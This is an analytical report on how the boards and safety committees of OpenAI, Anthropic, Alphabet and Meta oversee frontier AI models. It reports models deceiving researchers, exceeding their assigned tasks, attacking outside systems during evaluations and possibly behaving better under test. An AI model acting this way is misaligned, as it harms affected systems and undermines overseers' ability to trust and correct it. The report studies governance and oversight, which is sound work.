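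Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says Christiano joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. As an observer, he can question executives and argue with directors, but he can't vote on strategy or on whether to keep the chief executive. He can vote on who the company's directors are, because he sits on the Foundation's board, which chooses them.

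That vote may matter less than it seems. Before Christiano arrived, according to Not For Private Gain, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors, they would mostly be asking those same directors to vote for their own removal.

The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to have, within a year, at least two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, including the SSC's chair. Christiano is the second such director. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano wouldn't count if "current" means someone who was already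 a director in October 2025, but that reading seems strained, since the purpose of the promise was surely to get a second director with no seat on the company's board.

### How the Safety and Security Committee began

The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left OpenAI, where they jointly led research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2024).

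At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness, the team that tests for catastrophic risks.

Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI. The committee had plenty of technical expertise, but all of its experts ran the work under review. Altman, their chief executive, was also a member, so an employee who thought a safety process was poor would have had to say so in front of him. The three outside directors had no expert among them until Kolter joined in August.

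In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By November 2025 it had four members, all directors, and Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher among them.

If the other four members have stayed and the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano together need only one more vote to order a delay. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed the votes of two of the three other members. Christiano's vote on the committee could well matter more than his vote on the larger Foundation board.

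### What the committee learns before a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The SSC oversees the leadership's decision and can hold up the model's release if it isn't satisfied.

The committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said the committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release, and would meet regularly with the safety and security teams. The full board gets periodic briefings.

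This is a big improvement on 2022, when outside directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Reports on future models give the committee time to object before the company picks a launch date. Meetings with the safety teams let the committee hear from people below the chief executive, though how much it learns depends on how frank they are.

The committee has very little independent help, though. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they are employees of the company whose models the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to helping the committee, whose members are all part-time.

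Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Three or four evaluators who worked only for the committee could rerun a suspicious test or point members to the worrying parts of a long report, though it would be odd for the Foundation to duplicate 200 researchers.

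In principle, the committee can also draw on outside specialists. When the committee began, OpenAI said it would consult Rob Joyce and John Carlin, both former US cybersecurity officials. OpenAI, rather than the committee, was to retain them. Joyce was already advising the company on security. Neither man is an expert in judging whether a language model is deceptive.

In December 2025, OpenAI planned another advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, to bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with its own teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). This may well make the products safer, but it gives the added expertise to management. The SSC still has to rely on Kolter and Christiano to judge what management tells it.

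### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

A nonprofit's mission is hard to protect once its business has shareholders. The two attorneys general reviewed the restructuring for about a year, and many of the commitments they obtained concern the SSC.

The committee stays with the Foundation and oversees safety in both development and deployment. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model is within the risk limits of OpenAI's own policy. This last power lets members use their own judgement, which is the main reason to have experts among them. Otherwise, management could answer every objection by pointing out that the model had passed, and the committee would only be checking that staff had followed the procedure.

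California's memorandum also gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the Foundation. An approval right could be stronger than a power to delay. If four members split two to two, a release that needed their approval would be blocked, but one they could only vote to delay would go ahead. Outsiders can't tell which rule applies, because OpenAI has not published the contract. The memorandum says only that the right should match pre-restructuring practice, which is not public either.

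On safety issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under the memorandum, safety issues include all actions and decisions of SSC members in that role, so the directors presumably can't treat a question the committee takes up as purely commercial.

As an observer, Kolter is entitled to receive everything that the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about safety and security. That gives him the same information as the directors, but no more. If executives don't tell the directors about a problem, as happened to the outside directors in 2023, he won't learn of it this way either. His better source is probably the committee's own contact with the safety teams.

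The Foundation could fix the lack of staff under the memorandum, which requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC has no analysts of its own, it is probably because the Foundation's board hasn't insisted on them. Most members of that board are also directors of the company, which would have to pay for the analysts.

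The promises have some legal force. Disputes about the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, though he can act only on what he knows. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In the same article, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

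### Has the committee used its power?

In that interview Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. But on 12 May 2026 he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

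Kolter's sworn, specific testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, although OpenAI had an interest in showing the jury that its safety oversight worked, and Kolter did not say which models he meant or what was wrong with them. The informal requests are perhaps more encouraging than the two formal ones, because a committee has to understand a report fairly well to notice that data are missing. A member like Kolter should make the most difference in noticing such gaps.

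The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. It could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. A week's delay to finish a test is much easier to accept than one that lets a competitor launch first.

One delay that preceded his testimony was publicly known. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Altman announced in July 2025 that OpenAI was postponing a model whose weights anyone could download. He said the team needed more time for safety tests and for a review of "high-risk areas". Caution made sense because a company can't recall such a model once people have copies. The delay could have been one of the committee's two formal requests, but nothing public confirms that.

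The SSC faced a much harder test in 2026. On 27 June, about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later. A safety researcher on the board would probably have wanted to question both decisions, if the committee heard of them. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

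In August OpenAI paused some training and evaluation, partly because of the attack and partly because GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, seemed to be reaching the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for classifying Astra as Critical before the framework set out what safeguards such a model needs. This gap shows why the committee's power to go beyond written policy matters, because someone had to judge whether improvised safeguards were good enough.

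OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The SSC had the authority to stop the release, so it evidently did not block it permanently. It does not seem to be public whether the members approved the release unanimously, attached conditions or first asked for a delay.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

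This is the clearest public case of OpenAI withholding a model on safety grounds, and it was probably expensive. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents it as the company's choice. The SSC may have forced the decision, agreed with it or only been told about it, and each would lead to a very different judgment of the committee. If management cancelled the model unprompted, the decision reflects well on management but is almost no evidence about the board.

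Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the committee, 19 days before OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. The timing is the only public evidence of a connection, and OpenAI had already paused some work in August, before he joined.

These events also suggest a possible gap in the SSC's powers. The commitments clearly allow it to halt a release but are less explicit about halting a training run or an internal test, although the committee oversees the company's "model development" practices and its approval right may well extend that far. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any release, so a committee that examined models closely only at a final review would have been too late to prevent the attack, however expert its members were.

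### Why Christiano joined

Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective guesses. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

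Christiano argues that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves, which could speed up progress so much that superintelligent systems follow within months. He also argues that because developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, an agent may learn to seek power and hide what it is doing when that earns more reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical. If he is right on both points, a developer might have only a short time to notice a problem and slow down.

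A sceptic could object that by joining the board of a company he considers off track, Christiano makes it look more responsible whether or not he changes anything. He seems to have anticipated this objection. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

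That is a demanding standard for the committee he joined. Outsiders know that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but not what the SSC did about it, and they know of the committee's two formal delays only because Elon Musk sued. The committee could publish the date of each delay, the type of risk and what the company changed before release without giving attackers useful information. Until it does, outsiders won't be able to verify most of what Kolter and Christiano contribute.

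## Anthropic: generalist directors and outside reviewers

In 2023, three years before he joined OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of Anthropic's directors. He has since left the trust. As of late October 2026, none of the trustees, and none of the directors from outside the company, had trained a frontier model or tested one for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic relies for that knowledge on its own staff and on METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews what developers claim about them.

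### The trustees

The trust holds a class of Anthropic's stock that has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company.

| Trustee | Background | Main kind of expertise | 2023 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
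| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health and social enterprise | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Technical and safety | Yes | No |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | National security and technology policy | Yes | No |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Social enterprise | Yes | No |
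| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Running nonprofits | Yes | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | National security | No | Yes |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Economics and public policy | No | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | Physics and large scientific projects | No | Yes |

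In its securities filing, Anthropic says the trust is meant to have trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. Nobody has covered AI safety the way Christiano did.

Stubbs comes closest. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can answer the same question differently each time. He also helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few physicists had expected. Someone with that history should be good at noticing when a conclusion goes beyond its data, but that isn't the same as having experience testing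 whether a model is hiding what it can do.

The trustees could still fill the gap. One of the five seats was empty in late October because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

### The directors

| Director | Background | Main kind of expertise | Who elects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive; earlier led research at OpenAI | Technical and safety | Common shareholders |
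| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president and the board's chair | Running an AI company | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Investing in technology companies | Investors with preferred shares |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | Technology business and board experience | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official; earlier finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Finance and government | The trust |
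| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Medicine and regulated products | The trust |
| Vacant in early October 2026 | Jay Kreps, head of the data software company Confluent, resigned in May | Software engineering | The trust |

Dario Amodei is the only director with technical and safety expertise, and he runs the company whose claims the board has to check. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent committee has two AI safety researchers.

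When the trust appointed Narasimhan, its appointees held four of the seven board seats, a majority that lasted until Kreps resigned. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), which the pseudonymous writer loops based on the company's certificate of incorporation. So if the trust's three directors had opposed a release that the other three wanted, the release would have gone ahead. Filling the empty seat therefore matters regardless of what the new director knows about AI.

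### Anthropic's case for generalists

Anthropic has argued for its choice of directors and trustees mostly when announcing appointments. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in "one of the most regulated industries", and that Anthropic thinks every day about getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale. When Bernanke joined the trust, she pointed to his work on how economies react to disruption, and he said that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it" (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it described the trust's make-up as a recognition that AI will affect more than technology or business.

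This argument depends on management having the technical knowledge, which it does. Anthropic employs many people who can design a test for a dangerous capability, but far fewer who have taken a drug through approval or run a central bank in a financial crisis. Adding another safety researcher to the board may therefore help less than adding someone who has had to recall a product.

Narasimhan's background is also more relevant than it looks. Drug companies often have to interpret trials in which a side effect never appears. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The same calculation gives 14% for a model that fails 20 times out of 20. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of patients or attempts. A drug executive has presumably met this reasoning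 many times, and would know to ask whether the staff had set the pass mark before they ran the test.

The comparison with drug development fails in two ways. An AI model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested, and nothing in Narasimhan's career would have taught him to worry about that, because drugs can't do it. A drug company also has to persuade a regulator whose own specialists can rerun the analysis and refuse approval. Novartis's directors can know less about toxicology because those specialists exist, but Anthropic's directors have no comparable agency to rely on.

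### "Not an AI safety body"

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely and thinks the danger of human extinction is high, read the securities filing and concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The word "continues" suggests he did not think the latest appointments had changed this.

He is clearly right about the trustees' expertise, but whether it matters depends on which of their jobs they are doing. Their main power is to choose directors, and people can choose an expert without being one, as hospital trustees do when they hire a chief surgeon. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. As an example of what the trust would do instead, it described making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully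 rather than rush to be first to market. Bernanke is probably better at thinking about incentives than most machine learning researchers.

But the trustees have now put four people on the board (Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan), and none is a safety researcher. These generalist trustees would have a good answer to Mowshowitz if they had appointed expert directors instead of more generalists.

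The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, according to Anthropic (2026). The gap in expertise directly weakens this advice. A trustee who has never run an evaluation can advise on how governments will react to a model, but can say little about whether the model was evaluated well. When Anthropic set up the trust, it promised that the board would benefit from trustees with "deep expertise" in areas key to the company's mission. Since Christiano left, the board has had to get its safety advice elsewhere.

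### What the board and the trustees receive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has formally required regular briefings for the trustees since April 2026, when the same revision also gave them their say over outside reviews.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one case in which the directors and trustees must both approve a risk report. This is when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because of marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors have similar ones. Approving such a report is partly a moral judgement about whether competitors doing the same thing is a good enough excuse, and a former central banker is as well placed to make it as anyone. It also depends on an estimate of how much rivals' models can already do and how good their safeguards are, and the trustees would have to take management's word for that.

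An outside review is mandatory only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. Otherwise, a review happens only if Anthropic invites one or the trustees ask for one. The trustees had not asked for one as of the August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: models with harmful aims, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on harmful aims, which gives some idea of what a director has to deal with, divides its argument into eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model having harmful aims in nearly all situations without anyone noticing) is "very unlikely". Four weaker sub-claims support it.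 Two are that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and two are that it is "unlikely".

Four weaker arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose the odds that a model is misaligned in this way start at 1 to 4, and that each independent argument halves them. Four such arguments would bring the odds down to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. But if all four depend on the model not realising when researchers are testing it, together they might be worth little more than one, and the odds would fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes. A lay director could learn to ask whether the arguments share a weak point, but would need help to judge the answer.

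The company also had Claude, its own model, review the assessment, but a board should not rely on that review to judge whether Claude is trustworthy.

### METR's access

METR's work at Anthropic became much deeper during 2026. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, after seeing an unredacted version. METR's October review of the misalignment claim was narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

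In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff desks, company computers and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

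METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October for its largest study, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Its team interviewed about 15 employees and examined computing budgets, staffing figures, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

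This is far more than a part-time director could do. A safety researcher on the board might read the same risk report and spot some of the same flaws, but wouldn't interview 15 people about it.

### What METR concluded

METR's reviewers mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low and disagreed with its reasons for thinking so.

In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If the other 15 people all answered "no" and were a fair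 sample of the staff, up to about 18% of the staff could still have disagreed.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used Opus 4.6 to automate an important field of research.

The October review of the misalignment claim follows the same pattern. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there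 were one.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate depends a good deal on the method, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

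This matters to the board because Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not said so in its August report. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

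### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the speed-up but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It also cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to what happens next. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

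The stated reason for the redactions is fair, since someone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

The public version of the August risk report also gave a slightly different impression from the private one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was true of that figure, but "roughly two" would have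 told readers more, as METR suggested. However, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

For the misalignment review, too, the private version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI's old board considered as a director. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that developers' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

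Directors don't have this problem, at least in principle. They owe the company loyalty and aren't competitors, so Anthropic has no good reason to hide the evidence from them. They could read everything METR read, but they lack someone independent who can explain what it means.

### What a lay director would have missed

A director could spot some of the weaknesses METR found without knowing anything about AI. Any director could ask how many people answered a survey, and might be surprised that only sixteen did. A claim that a speed-up is "not yet by a factor of 2" should prompt anyone to ask for the actual figure. Bernanke, who spent decades as an academic economist, would probably have noticed the leading questions and coarse answer options faster than most machine learning researchers.

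By contrast, even an expert could not have found the miscounted answer in a summary. Finding it required access to the individual responses and the patience to count them.

The same goes for a worse mistake, which Anthropic disclosed itself. For 11 months, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off in conversations between Claude and the contractors who rate its answers. There were 133 million such exchanges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on the risk as a result. A virologist on the board could not have learned from the February report that the filters were off, but an audit of which safeguards were running might have found it.

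Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered in August that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident in them. They were gathering material for METR, which had not yet reviewed anything. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

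Other weaknesses do take a specialist to spot. METR objected that the February report considered only the full automation of research and overlooked the danger from a large speed-up before that point. A reader has to know how AI research works to notice this gap in the argument. The generalists on Anthropic's board would probably have followed the argument as written and found it sensible.

The easiest thing for a lay director to miss may be why METR agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. A board summary could truthfully have said "METR agrees that the risk is low", and most directors would have moved to the next item. But METR's was an inability argument, meaning that the risk was low because the models weren't yet capable enough. Such an argument may no longer hold for a more capable model, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Directors could have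 relied on the conclusion for longer if the risk had been low because the safeguards worked. An experienced evaluator would see at once which kind of argument METR was making.

Even a safety researcher on Anthropic's board in early 2026 could easily have underestimated the acceleration and reassured the other directors. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

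### Who can weigh a disagreement

Dario Amodei is the only director who can follow the technical argument when METR and management disagree, and he is part of management. The matter would naturally go first to Narasimhan and Liddell on the safety and risk committee. They could establish what the two sides disagreed about and what evidence would settle it, and Narasimhan must have seen many disputes between drug reviewers and a company's own scientists. But they could not judge for themselves whether METR's way of combining benchmarks was a good measure of research speed. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

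The committee could act on the more worrying view until someone resolves the dispute. In August that would have meant treating the threshold as crossed, which is roughly the position Anthropic reached in November. Applying this rule takes no expertise, and it seems sensible for decisions the company can't undo. But it makes the choice of reviewer very important, because management could avoid most disputes by hiring one who seldom objects. The trustees' right to approve the reviewer is supposed to prevent this, but they couldn't do the review themselves, so they would find it hard to recognise a lenient reviewer.

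In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

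METR's published reviews are decent evidence against the charge of softness. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and "far from adequate" in October, then suggested in November that the company had missed its own warning threshold. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do this. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can't delay a release and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Only the board could make a decision based on a critical review, so relying on outside reviewers instead of expert directors still requires directors who understand the reviews.

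Outside reviews may also come too late to inform the board's decisions. METR published its review of the February research claim in May, and its reviews of the August report in October and November. Anthropic may have seen drafts earlier, but a board that had to vote on a release in August could not have waited until autumn for a review. The six METR staff who now work inside the company might shorten the delay, particularly if they can speak to the directors without going through management.

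### Have the trustees changed a release?

The trust cannot directly stop a release. It is entitled to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops, who assumes the notice is meant to give the trust's directors a chance to intervene. The trustees can also advise management, ask for an outside review, or replace the directors they elected. Removing a director over a single model would be drastic, so the trustees' influence on any one release must come mostly from persuasion.

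Anthropic has held back at least one important model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic with a list of decisions that had cost the company money and made AI safer, including the decision to delay Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The delay is good evidence that management will sometimes wait, but very weak evidence about the trustees, who might have insisted on it, supported it, or been briefed after Amodei had decided.

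OpenAI's safety committee had the same problem until its chair testified under oath in a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees could state, without waiting for a lawsuit, how often they have asked management to delay a model and whether management agreed. They could do this in the closing commentary they already write for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

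## Google, Meta and xAI: AI developers inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic do little except build and sell AI, so their directors can give it most of their attention. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models, is a division of Alphabet, and Alphabet's directors also oversee a search engine, YouTube, a cloud business and self-driving cars. Meta's directors oversee Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as well as its AI models. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

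The boards of Alphabet and Meta each met eight times in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Directors also have to deal with lawsuits, acquisitions and executive pay in those meetings, so they can't look closely at every new model, and executives make most of the decisions about them.

A rich parent company has some advantages for safety. Alphabet made $132 billion in profit in 2025, so it could delay a model for three months more easily than a company that depends on its models for revenue. A disaster would also hurt Alphabet's other businesses, which gives it another reason for caution. But AI is no longer a minor part of Alphabet's business. Its capital spending rose 74% to $91 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's voting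 results.

### Who sits on the boards

The table counts a director as having technical expertise if an official biography, or a developer's technical report on a model, shows that the person has built, trained or tested machine-learning models or runs a research group that does. A director has safety expertise if the person has researched safeguards or how AI models cause harm, or has evaluated models for danger. A computer science degree doesn't count, and neither does running or investing in an AI company. A director is independent if the company says the person meets its stock exchange's independence standards.

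The table covers everyone whom shareholders elected at Alphabet and Meta in mid-2026, and five of SpaceX's directors.

| Company | Director | Background | AI expertise | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page | Google co-founder | Neither | No |
| Alphabet | Sergey Brin | Google co-founder; contributor to Gemini, Google's main AI model | Technical | No |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive | Neither | No |
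| Alphabet | John Hennessy (chair) | Computer scientist; former president of Stanford | Neither | Yes |
| Alphabet | Frances Arnold | Nobel-winning chemist; her laboratory uses AI to design enzymes | Technical | Yes |
| Alphabet | Marty Chávez | Former finance chief of Goldman Sachs | Neither | Yes |
| Alphabet | John Doerr | Venture capitalist | Neither | Yes |
| Alphabet | Roger Ferguson | Economist; former vice chair of the Federal Reserve | Neither | Yes |
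| Alphabet | Ram Shriram | Investor; former Amazon executive | Neither | Yes |
| Alphabet | Robin Washington | Salesforce's president and finance chief | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (chair) | Founder and chief executive | Neither | No |
| Meta | Robert Kimmitt | Lawyer; former diplomat and Treasury official | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Peggy Alford | eBay's finance chief | Neither | Yes |
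| Meta | Marc Andreessen | Netscape co-founder; venture capitalist | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | John Arnold | Former energy trader; philanthropist | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Patrick Collison | Chief executive of Stripe | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | John Elkann | Chief executive of the investment company Exor | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Andrew Houston | Chief executive of Dropbox | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Nancy Killefer | Former McKinsey partner and Treasury official | Neither | Yes |
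| Meta | Charles Songhurst | Technology investor; former Microsoft strategist | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Dana White | Chief executive of the Ultimate Fighting Championship | Neither | Yes |
| Meta | Tony Xu | Chief executive of DoorDash | Neither | Yes |
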